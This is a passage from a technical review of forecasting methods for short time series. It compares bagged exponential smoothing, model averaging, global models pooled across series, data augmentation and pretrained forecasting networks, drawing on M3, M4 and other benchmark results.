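5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, fit ETS to the original and to every artificial series, letting AICc choose the form each time, and average the forecasts.

The 2014 version by Bergmeir and colleagues uses blocks of 24 values for monthly data and eight for quarterly and yearly data. Its pool has 30 series, including the original.

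Blocks of 24 months leave little to resample in a short series. The shop's 36 training months contain only 13 such blocks. Months 13 to 24 appear in all of them, while months 1 and 36 each appear in only one, so the artificial series would keep repeating the middle year. Shorter blocks would vary more but preserve less of the dependence between months.

Bergmeir and colleagues tested two versions on 2,829 M3 series. The first fits ordinary ETS to each artificial series. The second transforms each artificial series, then fits only additive forms of ETS. The table gives the mean symmetric percentage error.

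| Series | ETS | Bagged ETS | Bagged ETS, transformed | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 645 yearly | 18.66 | 17.49 | 18.26 | 16.97 |
| 756 quarterly | 9.84 | 10.03 | 10.06 | 8.96 |
| 1,428 monthly | 14.38 | 14.35 | 13.74 | 13.89 |

On monthly data the second version cut the error of ETS by 4.4% and had the lowest error of any method compared. On quarterly data both versions did slightly worse than ETS by this measure but slightly better by MASE. Theta beat both on yearly and quarterly data.

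The slides conclude that the second version significantly outperformed every M3 entry on monthly data. But their test on percentage error gives a p-value of 0.087 against both Theta and the commercial program ForecastPro, so its lead over those two could be chance. The working paper by Bergmeir and colleagues reports a significant lead over all entries on MASE. The M3 test values had been public for more than a decade by then, whereas the original entrants forecast without seeing them.

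### Where the gain from bagging comes from

Refitting ETS to an artificial series can change the data that the forecast starts from, the fitted parameters and the form of the model all at once. *Exploring the sources of uncertainty* (Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir, 2018) separated the effects of these changes using 4,004 series from the M and M3 contests, with 99 artificial versions of each.

In one example, AICc chose an ETS model with a seasonal component and no trend for a monthly series of 126 values. On 99 artificial versions of the series, it chose that model only 27 times and a model with a trend about a third of the time. Different random noise would therefore often have led the forecaster to another model, even with more than ten years of data.

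The table gives the mean symmetric percentage error over all the series for six strategies.

| Strategy | What varies | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one model by AICc | Nothing | 13.90 | 14.71 |
| Average all forms, weighted by information criterion | Form | 13.60 | – |
| Full bagging | Data, parameters and form | 13.70 | 14.04 |
| Fit to the original every form chosen on an artificial series, weighted by how often it was chosen | Form | 13.65 | 13.99 |
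| Apply the one chosen model to every artificial series | Data | 13.95 | 14.48 |
| Refit the one chosen form to get many parameter sets | Parameters | 13.76 | 14.45 |

Varying only the model form gave slightly lower errors than full bagging for both ETS and ARIMA. For ARIMA, the gain over picking one model was 4.9%, compared with 4.6% for full bagging. Varying only the data helped ARIMA a little but did not help ETS. Varying only the parameters helped ETS but raised ARIMA's average MASE from 1.246 to 1.318. Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that most of bagging's gain comes from allowing for uncertainty about which model is right.

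Full bagging can also make forecasts worse. On the quarterly series of the M contest, it raised the error of ETS from 16.41 to 17.75, whereas fitting the model forms found on the artificial series to the original data gave an error of 16.36. The artificial series help find plausible models, but forecasting directly from them adds noise.

Series length made no significant difference to the gain from full bagging. The one relevant exception among the other strategies was varying the model's form for monthly series with ARIMA, where the gain was 0.067 percentage points smaller for each extra month of history, or about four points smaller for five extra years.

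Weighting models by AICc takes the least computation of the strategies in the table and needs no resampling. A common formula makes each weight proportional to $\exp(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta$ is the model's distance from the lowest AICc. Three forms with values of 100, 101 and 104 get weights of 57%, 35% and 8%, whereas selection would use only the first form, even though its AICc is just one point lower than the second's. The method works for the 30 forms of ETS but not across ETS and ARIMA, for the same reason that selection by AICc doesn't.

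### Weights learned from the features of a series

When a series is too short to estimate model weights from its own errors, a forecaster may be able to learn them from a large collection of other series. FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), which came second in the M4 contest, works this way. Its developers held back the last values of many reference series, forecast them with every candidate method and recorded the errors. They described each series by features such as autocorrelation and trend strength, then trained boosted trees to turn those features into weights for the methods. For a new series, the forecaster computes the features and uses the trained trees to get the weights, without needing validation errors from that series.

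Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, compared ways of combining five sets of M4 forecasts from ARIMA, Theta, damped exponential smoothing, an average of three smoothing methods, and the contest winner ES-RNN. FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) was the best on average. They found averaging more robust than selecting one model or stacking, which trains a second model to combine the forecasts. On daily series, however, the five did about equally well, and only stacking improved on them.

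The quality of FFORMA's weights depends on how closely the new series resembles the reference series. The series for an ordinary product probably has features similar to those of many monthly series in M4, but features estimated from 36 months of data are noisy.

Simple averages did well in the same contest. *Forecast combinations*, a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), reports that an equal-weight combination ranked third on the yearly series and that the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts.

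### Recent tests, from COVID-19 counts to intensive care

*Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* is one of the few recent studies to average a statistical model with machine-learning models on a single short series. It uses 190 weekly counts of COVID-19 cases in Ontario, from January 2020 to October 2023. The models are ARIMA, a random forest and XGBoost, tuned with rolling-origin evaluation over 12 expanding training sets.

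The study averages the models using non-negative weights that sum to one, chosen to minimise squared relative errors on rolling forecasts. It fits a separate set of weights for each combination of forecast horizon (one to six weeks) and number of weeks of data available to the models after a turning point (one to four), giving 24 sets and 48 free parameters.

The average had the lowest rescaled percentage error at every horizon plotted. It was also among the most accurate methods however many weeks had passed since the turning point. This fits the idea that ARIMA's quick reaction and the trees' steadier long-range forecasts complement each other. But the comparison doesn't include a simple average, which the study leaves for later work, so it can't show that the 48 fitted numbers made the forecasts more accurate than equal weights would have. The study also doesn't describe a separate period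 for scoring the weights. If the same forecasts were used to fit and score them, the average had a built-in advantage, since it could always put all its weight on the best model.

In the same study, ARIMA and XGBoost both had lower errors on a two-week forecast at the end of the series when trained only on the latest period, from March 2022, than when earlier periods were added. Old data can mislead after testing practices and variants have changed. The review by Wang and colleagues lists such breaks among the common reasons for combining models, because some models adapt faster than others.

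Fracarolli and Riezler's much larger test covers five intensive-care databases, 94 variables such as heart rate and lactate, and 14 models, with a 24-hour forecast horizon. At least 80% of the hourly values to be forecast are missing. The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to the best single model, for the smallest database, the largest, and the average of all five.

| Method | UMM, 4,490 stays | eICU, 77,115 stays | Mean of five |
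|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best model for each variable | −4.9% | −1.5% | −3.8% |
| Blend the five best for each variable, weighted by rank | −8.8% | −5.0% | −7.2% |
| Fitted weights, constrained and shrunk | −11.0% | −6.1% | −8.7% |

The rank weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so the forecaster only has to rank the models. Equal weights on the same five models did almost as well, at −7.0%, while choosing one set of five for all variables gave −4.9%. Choosing which models to include therefore mattered more than choosing their weights.

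Fitted weights did best only under constraints. The winning method forces them to be non-negative and to sum to one, then pulls them towards the rank weights. For a variable with $n$ validation measurements, the fitted weights make up a share $n/(n+500)$ of the final weights, and the rank weights make up the rest. With 12 measurements, as many as the shop has, the fitted share is about 2%, so the variable would use the rank weights almost unchanged. The constant 500 suits these data but might not suit sales.

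The gain was largest for the third of variables measured least often, at 11.9%, compared with 3.1% for the third measured most often. This is encouraging for short series, but the setting differs importantly from the shop's because the models learned from thousands of patients and only some variables had few measurements.

Learned weights can also beat simple averages when data are plentiful. Fracarolli and Riezler cite this result for 50 general-purpose data sets, from the work behind *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025). That benchmark kept only data sets with enough observations to train both the forecasters and the method that combines them.

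### When one model is the better choice

An average loses to its best member if the other members are bad enough. For two forecasts, let B's error have a standard deviation $k$ times A's. The equal-weight average beats A only if

$$k < \sqrt{r^2+3} - r$$

An equal-weight average of two unbiased forecasts is more accurate than the better forecast alone only if the worse model's root-mean-square error is below a certain multiple of the better model's. That multiple is 1.30 when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, 1.11 at 0.8 and 1.05 at 0.9. When errors are strongly correlated, including a model that is more than about 10% worse therefore makes the average less accurate than the better model alone.

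On M4 monthly series cut to 36 months, LightGBM's MASE was 22% above that of ETS. If these scores are a rough guide to $k$, averaging the two methods would help only when the correlation between their errors is below about 0.6. The correlation is probably higher, since both methods miss the same noise, in which case adding LightGBM to the pool would make the forecasts less accurate.

One very poor forecast can also make the average of a larger pool less accurate. If four forecasts each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average has an error variance of 0.85. Adding a fifth with twice their error standard deviation and the same correlation raises the variance to 1.22, which is worse than any of the original four alone. Using the median limits the damage, as does a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme forecasts before averaging. With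 three or more forecasts, the median is unaffected by how far a single outlier lies from the rest.

When Fracarolli and Riezler added boosted trees, ARIMA and ETS to their pool, the trees became the best single model on validation data in all five databases. An equally weighted average of the pool no longer beat the trees, but weights fitted to each variable still lowered the error by 2.9 to 5.9%. With far less data to fit the weights, the trees alone might have been the better choice.

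To pick one model for its accuracy, the forecaster must know that it is clearly better than the others, and 12 validation errors rarely show that. Better evidence usually comes from outside the series, such as a forecasting competition on thousands of similar series, or from the nature of the problem. For example, a tree model that can't forecast above its training range should be left out of an average for a fast-growing product, however well it scored last year. A single model is also easier to explain to the people who order the stock, which can justify picking one when averaging is expected to improve accuracy by only a per cent or two.

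The shop with 36 training months can use AICc to choose a form of ETS and, separately, the orders of an ARIMA model without holding out any of those months. Averaging the two forecasts with equal weights needs no validation errors and avoids having to choose between ETS and ARIMA, which AICc can't be used to compare. The shop could then use its few held-out months only to check whether the average beats the seasonal naive forecast.

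## Can data from other series make up for a short history?

The shop with 48 months of sales for one product probably sells other products too. FFORMA learns from other series how to weight forecasts, and a forecaster can go further by training the forecasting model itself on them. This is called a global model, and it has one set of parameters fitted to the windows of every product. With 12 lags, 100 products with 48 months of sales each give 3,600 windows.

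A global autoregression has 13 parameters because each product's forecast depends only on its own lags. A vector autoregression for the same 100 products would have 120,000 coefficients.

Pooling lowers the variance of the forecasts but adds bias when the products behave differently. Take the first-order autoregression again, and suppose the products' coefficients vary around an average $\phi$ with standard deviation $\tau$. Estimating a separate coefficient from each product's $n$ windows adds about $1/n$ of the noise variance to the squared error. Using one coefficient for all $K$ products adds roughly

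$$\frac{1}{nK} + \frac{\tau^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

The first part is estimation error, which now shrinks as the number of products grows. The second is the error from treating different products alike. With 100 products, 36 windows each and an average coefficient of 0.5, pooling is more accurate if $\tau$ is below about 0.14. With 360 windows each, $\tau$ must be below 0.05. *Forecasting with panel data* (2024) derives a similar trade-off for more general models. When series are long, forecasts from individual estimates are on average at least as accurate as pooled ones, however many series the pool contains.

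### Putting the series on one scale

If a global model is trained on raw sales, a product that sells 10,000 units a month would dominate the training. A 10% error on that product is 1,000 units, while a 10% error on a product that sells 10 is one unit, and squaring the errors makes the ratio a million to one. Forecasters therefore rescale each series first. *Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation* (Bandara, Hewamalage and colleagues, 2020) divides each series by its mean and takes logarithms. It then subtracts each window's own level, so that a growing product's later windows resemble its earlier ones.

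Dividing each series by its mean equalises the levels but not the spreads. If two products both average 100 units but one typically varies by 5 and the other by 40, the second gets 64 times the weight in a squared-error loss. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, put the spreads on a common scale by dividing each series by the denominator of MASE, the average absolute error of a naive forecast. A single divisor can't correct for variance that changes within a series.

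Rescaling also discards information. The share of time that a road lane is occupied can't exceed 1, but after rescaling, a lane near capacity may look the same as one that is half empty. Products with low sales also tend to have noisier sales relative to their average, but rescaled data don't show which products those are. In tests with a neural network on many data sets, Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that rescaling lowered the average MASE by 5% but raised the mean absolute error in original units by 2%. Giving the network each series' scale as an extra input kept the improvement in MASE and brought the absolute error to 0.4% below that of the unscaled version.

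### A bound on the error of a pooled model

Montero-Manso and Hyndman use a standard result from learning theory to compare global and local models. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the training examples and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error on new ones, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of forecasting functions that the training procedure can choose from, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of functions in it, and $N$ is the number of independent examples. The bound fails with probability at most $\delta$.

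The proof first applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single function fixed in advance. The chance that the function's average error over $N$ independent examples lies at least $t$ from its expected value is at most $2e^{-2Nt^2}$. Choosing among $|\mathcal{H}|$ functions multiplies this bound by at most $|\mathcal{H}|$. Setting the product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root.

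A computer stores each parameter as a 64-bit number, so a model with $k$ parameters can represent at most $2^{64k}$ functions. For the 12-lag autoregression with 13 parameters, $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 577. With $\delta = 0.05$ and one product's 36 windows, the square root is 2.84, which is useless because no error can exceed 1. With 3,600 windows from 100 products, $N$ is 100 times larger and the model class is the same, so the square root falls tenfold to 0.284.

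Fitting 100 separate autoregressions doesn't bring this benefit. Their combined class contains every combination of the 100 models' possible fits, so $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ grows 100 times along with the data and the term stays at 2.83. A global model could have as many parameters as all 100 autoregressions together, 1,300, and still have the same guarantee, which is Montero-Manso and Hyndman's argument for making global models more complex than local ones. For the 12-8-1 network with 113 weights, the term is 0.83 when the network is trained on all 100 products, compared with 8.3 on one.

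The tenfold gain assumes independent examples, but sales windows from one series overlap, so $N$ has to be an effective sample size. Products in one shop also share good and bad months. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, 100 products count as about nine independent ones, and the term shrinks only threefold. The bound is also a worst case, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat comparing two bounds as a heuristic, since the model with the better bound can still forecast worse.

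### Why a global model can match any local forecasts

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a single function for all products need not be more restrictive than one function for each. Suppose a local method produces a forecast for each of $K$ series. If all the series differ, a single function can map each complete history to the forecast that the local method made for it. Identical series cause no problem, because a local method that depends only on the history gives them the same forecast. Conversely, a local method can match any global function by using it for every series.

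This guarantees only that a suitable function exists. The function in the proof is in effect a lookup table of existing local forecasts, which may be poor. A training procedure that minimises the pooled error may also produce a quite different function.

The proof also lets the function use the whole history. If a global model sees only 12 lags, two products with the same last 12 months get the same forecast even if their earlier years differ, whereas separately fitted models could give them different forecasts. Global models therefore need more lags than local ones to be equally flexible. This is a serious restriction when the series are short, because the window can't be longer than the shortest series unless the forecaster pads or drops that series.

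### Tests on competition data

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested deliberately simple global models, without seasonal adjustment or tuning, against automatic ARIMA, ETS and other local methods. On the 617 monthly series of the M-competition, a linear autoregression with about 25 lags had a lower MASE than every local method. The autoregression used 25 coefficients for the whole collection, whereas the ARIMA models used about 1,600 in total.

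Increasing the number of lags from 12 to 13 alone cut the error by almost 30%. With 13 lags, a model can forecast January by adding last year's change from December to January to this December's sales, which requires sales from 13 months earlier. The shop couldn't estimate 25 lags from 36 months of one product's sales, which give only 11 windows, but a hundred such products give 1,100.

The global linear model beat all three local methods on nearly all the collections tested, including tourism, hospital and web-traffic data. The exceptions were CIF 2016, a set of 72 monthly series, many of them short, and a set of 107 US economic indicators. On both, it still beat two of the three.

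Series length affected these results. On the 1,428 monthly M3 series, the linear model was much less accurate than the local methods when the shortest series limited the number of lags. A five-layer neural network came close to the local methods, while boosted trees with default settings did worse than the linear model. The linear model beat the local methods in a further M3 test that, for each number of lags, kept only the series long enough to supply them. Montero-Manso and Hyndman report the test error for every number of lags, but a forecaster has to choose the number without seeing the test months.

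Training one model on many series worked less well when the series differed widely. In one-step-ahead forecasts of all 100,000 M4 series, which range from hourly to yearly, a single linear model with 12 lags had a MASE of 0.928 and a single neural network with 12 lags had a MASE of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for ARIMA. Training a separate network for each frequency lowered the error to 0.763. Giving one network the frequency and other features of each series lowered it to 0.760, about the same as ARIMA.

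### Simulated series, alike and unlike

We can't tell how alike the series in a real collection are, so Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, simulated series from five known processes. The two linear processes were an autoregression with three lags and a seasonal autoregression that depends on the value a year earlier. The three nonlinear ones were the logistic map, which describes chaotic population growth; a threshold autoregression, which switches coefficients when the series crosses a set value; and the Mackey–Glass equation, which describes fluctuations in white blood cells.

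Each collection had 100 series. In the "alike" collections, one process with the same coefficients generated all the series, and in the "unlike" ones each series had its own coefficients. The table gives the mean symmetric percentage error, averaged over 100 or 1,000 simulated collections. Pooled regression is the global linear model, and the local column shows the best model fitted to each series separately.

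| Process | Series | Length | Local | Pooled regression | Recurrent network | Feed-forward network | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-lag autoregression | Alike | 18 | 18.79 | 17.71 | 18.12 | 18.91 | 19.25 |
| | Unlike | 180 | 19.93 | 21.72 | 20.88 | 22.21 | 21.85 |
| Seasonal autoregression | Alike | 24 | 4.90 | 4.93 | 4.90 | 4.86 | 5.19 |
| | Unlike | 240 | 21.20 | 22.02 | 22.15 | 22.98 | 22.84 |
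| Logistic map | Alike | 60 | 57.67 | 53.37 | 49.21 | 50.15 | 50.43 |
| | Unlike | 600 | 27.56 | 27.63 | 27.54 | 28.18 | 27.45 |
| Threshold autoregression | Alike | 60 | 22.26 | 21.21 | 20.57 | 20.69 | 21.09 |
| | Unlike | 240 | 27.16 | 26.67 | 25.93 | 26.00 | 25.82 |
| Mackey–Glass | Alike | 60 | 9.22 | 7.13 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 0.89 |
| | Unlike | 240 | 10.87 | 11.95 | 6.76 | 14.05 | 9.59 |

When the series were alike, the best global model beat the local one for every process. The global linear model was best on the three-lag autoregression, while networks or LightGBM were clearly best on the nonlinear processes. When the series were unlike, local models beat every global model on the linear processes. The best global model still led on the nonlinear processes, though only slightly on the logistic map.

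The local column makes local models look better on short series than they would in practice, because it includes models of the right form, and a real forecaster doesn't know that form. On the short seasonal series, a local model with one seasonal coefficient scored 4.90, but a local 12-lag autoregression scored 7.69. Pooling 100 series lowered the 12-lag model's score to 4.93. In the three-lag case, a local autoregression with ten lags had an error of 32.92 on 18 observations.

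Data from other series made up for a short history almost completely when the series were alike. A recurrent network trained on 100 three-lag series of 18 values each had an error of 18.12, compared with 18.04 for one trained on a single series of 1,800 values. The 100 series had identical coefficients and independent noise, which is the most favourable case possible, and no shop's products are that similar.

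The unlike series in the table are also much longer than the alike ones, which helps the local models. When the unlike three-lag series were short, the local ten-lag autoregression did worst, behind both pooled regression and the recurrent network.

Hewamalage and colleagues also mixed four versions of the logistic map in one collection and gave the models a label showing which version each series came from. With the label, the recurrent network's error fell from 38.27 to 36.68, while pooled regression stayed at 38.89. In a linear model, a group label only shifts the forecast up or down, but in a network it can also change how the forecast depends on the lags.

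### Between one model and many

A forecaster can also pool only partly. In the one-coefficient example, the best compromise gives the product's own estimate a weight of

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + (1-\phi^2)/n}$$

and the pooled average the rest. When $\tau$ is 0.14 and each product has 36 windows, $w$ is one half, and the added error is about 1.4% of the noise variance instead of 2.8% for either extreme. As $n$ grows, the weight moves to the product's own data. ES-RNN, the M4 winner, is partly pooled in a different way, because it shares the network's weights but gives each series its own smoothing parameters.

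Another option is to divide the collection into groups and train one global model for each. Montero-Manso and Hyndman split the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups, and the ten linear models together beat both the single global model and the local methods. Because the groups were random, the gain can't come from putting similar series together. The single model had too few parameters for 48,000 series, and the ten models together had ten times as many.

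In *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues grouped similar series instead. They described each series by features such as trend and autocorrelation, divided the collection into two groups, then three, and so on up to seven, and trained global models each time. This gave six forecasts for each series, which they averaged to limit the effect of any one bad grouping. The table gives the mean symmetric percentage error on five collections with short series.

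| Collection | Series | ETS | One pooled regression | Random groups | Similar groups | One recurrent network | Network, similar groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 monthly | 1,428 | 14.14 | 14.36 | 14.27 | 13.91 | 14.82 | 14.33 |
| Hospital, monthly | 767 | 17.46 | 17.56 | 17.59 | 17.43 | 19.80 | 19.30 |
| Household energy, monthly | 1,405 | 26.49 | 24.08 | 24.07 | 24.06 | 26.76 | 25.23 |
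| Tourism, quarterly | 427 | 15.07 | 15.86 | 15.79 | 15.16 | 15.99 | 16.39 |
| CIF 2016, monthly | 72 | 12.18 | 12.86 | 12.64 | 12.33 | 11.47 | 10.77 |

Grouping similar series lowered pooled regression's error on all five collections and the network's error on four. Grouping series at random changed the error of pooled regression very little. The grouped regression clearly beat ETS only on household energy. Its error of 13.91 on M3 is about the same as the 13.89 that Theta scored on the same series in the tests of bagging. The network had a large lead on CIF 2016, but 48 of the 72 series in that collection are simulated.

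Dividing a small collection of 100 products into five equal groups leaves each group with a fifth of the windows, and 36 noisy months are a weak basis for deciding which products are alike. *Time Series Data Augmentation as an Imbalanced Learning Problem* (2024) notes that even a whole collection can be too small to train a global model.

### Manufacturing extra series

When real series are scarce, a forecaster can create artificial ones, a practice called data augmentation. Bandara and colleagues compared three sources:

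- bootstrapped copies, made by the block method described for bagging
- averaged series, which blend several real series after stretching and compressing their time axes so that similar shapes line up
- simulated series from random mixtures of autoregressions, which need not resemble the real data

They either trained an LSTM on real and artificial series together, or trained it on artificial series first and then adapted it to the real ones. They made ten artificial series for each real one, except in the collection of five, where they made 200. The table gives the mean MASE for some of the versions.

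| Collection | Length | Exponential smoothing | LSTM, real series only | With bootstrapped copies | With averaged series | Trained first on simulated series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 electricity-demand series | 313 weeks | 1.047 | 0.956 | 0.907 | 1.050 | 0.940 |
| 299 household-energy series | 132 weeks | 1.284 | 0.818 | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.824 |
| 321 electricity customers | 146 weeks | 1.170 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.731 |
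| 111 cash machines | 105 weeks | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| 111 mixed monthly series | 51–126 months | 0.894 | 0.947 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.955 |

Bootstrapped copies helped most in the collection of five series, where they cut the error by 5%. In the other collections they changed it by less than 2% in either direction. A copy has the same trend and seasonal pattern as its original, so it adds training rows but not independent examples. Training on copies can make a network less sensitive to the exact arrangement of the noise, but it gives no new evidence about whether last December's peak will recur.

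The monthly collection is the closest to the shop's data, and exponential smoothing beat both the plain and the augmented LSTM on it. Across all five collections, the best of the 20 augmented versions ranked significantly ahead of the plain LSTM on percentage error but not on MASE. Its lead is probably somewhat inflated, because Bandara and colleagues used test scores to identify it as the best version.

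Augmentation often increases forecast error when real data are plentiful. In *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026) ran 4,218 training runs with five networks and seven benchmark data sets. Adding simulated series to the full training data raised the error in 67% of trials. With one simulated window for each real one, the average error fell by 2.3% for TimesNet and 1.6% for iTransformer, which model several variables together. It rose by 6.2% for the recurrent SegRNN, 8.1% for PatchTST and 19.2% for the linear model DLinear. Simulated series with both trend and seasonality did the least harm, probably because the benchmarks have both.

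Cazaux and colleagues then kept only 10% or 25% of the real windows. Adding simulated series improved on training with the reduced data alone in four of 16 comparisons for TimesNet, three for iTransformer and at most one for each of the other models. The number of simulated windows still depended on the size of the full data set, so there were between 2 and 20 for every real one. Fewer simulated windows might have worked better. Even a tenth of one of these benchmarks has far more than 36 observations, so the results are only indirect evidence about very short series.

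The choice of artificial series could also depend on what the forecaster has yet to learn. *DAD4TS* (2026) applies this idea to small data sets. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate series meant to improve the forecaster's accuracy.

### A short series with no relatives

Pooling is most valuable for a new product in an established range. Six months of sales can't show a December peak, but the histories of 50 similar products can. Someone with one short, unusual series has no such collection. Artificial copies of that series add no new information, and simulated series reflect only what the forecaster assumed when writing the simulator.

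Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that a forecaster with a single series can add any others to it, because their proof doesn't require the series to be related. For that forecaster, this shows only that a good global model could exist. The bound for global models covers the average error over the collection, and for one series alone the local model has the better worst-case guarantee if both models are chosen from the same class.

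A pooled model is also likely to forecast unusual series worst. Suppose the collection's average coefficient is 0.5 and the unusual product's is zero. The pooled model then adds 25% of the noise variance to that product's squared error, while estimating the coefficient from the product's own 36 windows adds 2.8%. Twelve months of held-out sales may not reveal the problem, because the pooled model would have a lower error over those months about one time in five, even against a forecast that used the product's true coefficient.

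## Do pretrained forecasting models solve the problem of short histories?

A shop with no similar products to learn from can still use a network that others have trained on millions of series. Chen and Wang describe zero-shot forecasting as applying such a model to a new series without re-estimating its parameters. On monthly series cut to their last 24 values, pretrained models beat the best statistical method by 4 to 6%, but with 48 values the lead disappeared. On daily market returns, they were less accurate than a one-coefficient autoregression fitted to an equally short history.

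### The history is input, not training data

The 12-8-1 network has 113 weights to fit from 24 windows. A pretrained model's weights are fixed before it receives the shop's data, so the 36 months serve only as input. The variance from fitting weights then depends on the pretraining data, which are plentiful. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) trained t0-alpha, a model with 102 million parameters, on 540 billion values, or about 5,300 per parameter.

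Noise in the shop's own history still adds error, because the model has to estimate how this series behaves from 36 noisy values. In the example of partial pooling, giving equal weight to a product's own coefficient and the average of all products halved the added error. A network trained on many such products would learn roughly this weighting, because it gives the lowest average error in training. No forecaster with only those 36 windows could do much better on average. In this example, pretraining therefore halves the error added by the short history but can't remove it.

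### Real and simulated training series

Developers train most of these models on a mixture of real and simulated series. For t0-alpha, the real series come from 89 public data sets on energy, transport, sales, health care and other subjects. These series supplied 12% of the training draws at first and 8% in the last phase. Another 26 to 39% were blends of real series. The rest came from simulators, which generate smooth random curves, networks of series that affect one another, and series with known effects from events such as price changes or closures.

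Large collections of real time series are scarcer than large collections of text or images, partly because companies keep their data private. Simulators can produce any number of series, and the true process behind each one is known.

During training, t0-alpha repeatedly forecasts the next 32 values of a series from all the earlier ones. It processes its input in blocks of 32 values. A 36-month history fills one block and the first four places of another, and the software pads the remaining 28 with blanks. The model needs no dates or frequency label, so it must detect a 12-month season from the values alone.

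### Networks trained on simulated exponential smoothing

The cleanest test of simulated training uses a simulator that matches the series to be forecast. Pablo Montero-Manso and Marcel Scharth ran this test in *The Simulacrum*. They drew smoothing parameters at random between 0 and 1, simulated a series for each draw, and trained a network to recover the parameters or forecast the next values. They compared the network with maximum likelihood, the usual method, which chooses the parameters that make the observed series most probable.

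The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated smoothing parameters. The first row uses 16 observations, and the others use series of 11 to 64 observations with a trend and a quarterly season. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.083, the variance of a uniform draw between 0 and 1.

| Parameter | Maximum likelihood | Network | Always guessing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, simple smoothing | 0.093 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
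| Level, full model | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.083 |
| Trend, full model | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.083 |
| Season, full model | 0.134 | 0.026 | 0.083 |

Maximum likelihood did worse than the constant guess in three of the four rows. The network did much better because it had learned in training which parameter values were likely, so it avoided extreme estimates from a few noisy points. A Bayesian estimator given the same uniform distribution scored 0.039 in the first row, almost the same as the network.

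Better parameter estimates led to better forecasts. Montero-Manso and Scharth measured the win rate, the share of series on which the network forecast with lower error than maximum likelihood, on 20,000 test series at each of three lengths (16, 32 and 64). The win rate rose above 50% with enough simulated training series. The network needed the fewest simulations at length 16 and the most at length 64, and it needed more for the three-parameter model than for simple smoothing. They present the win rates as smoothed curves for qualitative comparison, so these rankings are more reliable than the exact number of simulations at which the win rate passes 50%.

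The variance formulas imply this pattern. Maximum likelihood improves as the series grows, so the network has less to gain, and capturing a small gain takes more training. The two methods' forecast errors became almost equal well before length 64.

The same approach can replace AICc. In a test on simulated series, half of which had a trend, AICc chose a trend model for about 23% of the series without one. A network trained to classify the series made that mistake about 2% of the time, but it missed real trends somewhat more often (7%, compared with 4% for AICc).

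The advantage also held on real data. On the 1,001 series of the M-competition, some with fewer than 20 observations, the network's mean percentage error was 17.33%, compared with 18.55% for maximum likelihood. Part of that gain comes from training on the errors that the competition scores. A conventional fit that minimises errors one to three steps ahead, which is closer to the competition's measure, had an error of 17.63%. The network also had a lower median percentage error than Chronos-2, Amazon's pretrained model with about 120 million parameters, at all ten horizons reported.

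### When the simulated series are the wrong kind

Every forecast from a pretrained network depends on assumptions learned from its training series. For the unusual product whose true coefficient is zero in a collection averaging 0.5, the half-and-half compromise adds error equal to 6.9% of the noise variance with 36 windows, compared with 2.8% for the product's own estimate. With 360 windows, the compromise gives about 90% of the weight to the product's own data, and the added errors fall to 0.5% and 0.3%. Short histories therefore increase both the benefit of right assumptions and the damage from wrong ones.

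Montero-Manso and Scharth leave the effect of a wrong simulator to later work, but their tests on real data give a rough idea of how large it is. They trained one network on simulated ARIMA series, one on simulated exponential smoothing series, and one on mixtures of the two. The table shows each network's MASE.

| Real series | Trained on ARIMA | Trained on smoothing | Trained on mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
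| M-competition, yearly | 3.67 | 3.31 | 3.45 |
| M-competition, quarterly | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.65 |
| M3, yearly | 2.61 | 2.75 | 2.65 |
| M3, quarterly | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| M4, yearly | 3.08 | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| Tourism, yearly | 3.15 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

The choice of simulator changed the error by up to 11%, and neither pure simulator was always better. The mixture was best or joint best in four rows and never worst. However, it beat a simple average of the two specialised networks on only 48 to 59% of series, depending on the collection.

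A simulator that omits an important pattern, as SynForecast's first simulator largely omitted the daily cycle, does more harm than one that gets details slightly wrong. Simulating a wider range of processes reduces this risk, but it also gives the network a weaker prior for each new series, so pretraining helps less when the series is short.

### Monthly series cut to 24 and 48 values

The evidence closest to the shop's case comes from Ebrahim and colleagues. They used Google's TimesFM models and TiRex, a recurrent network, to forecast each monthly M4 series from only its last 24 or 48 values. The table gives the mean MASE.

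| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.952 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.050 | 0.972 |
| Combination of classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 |

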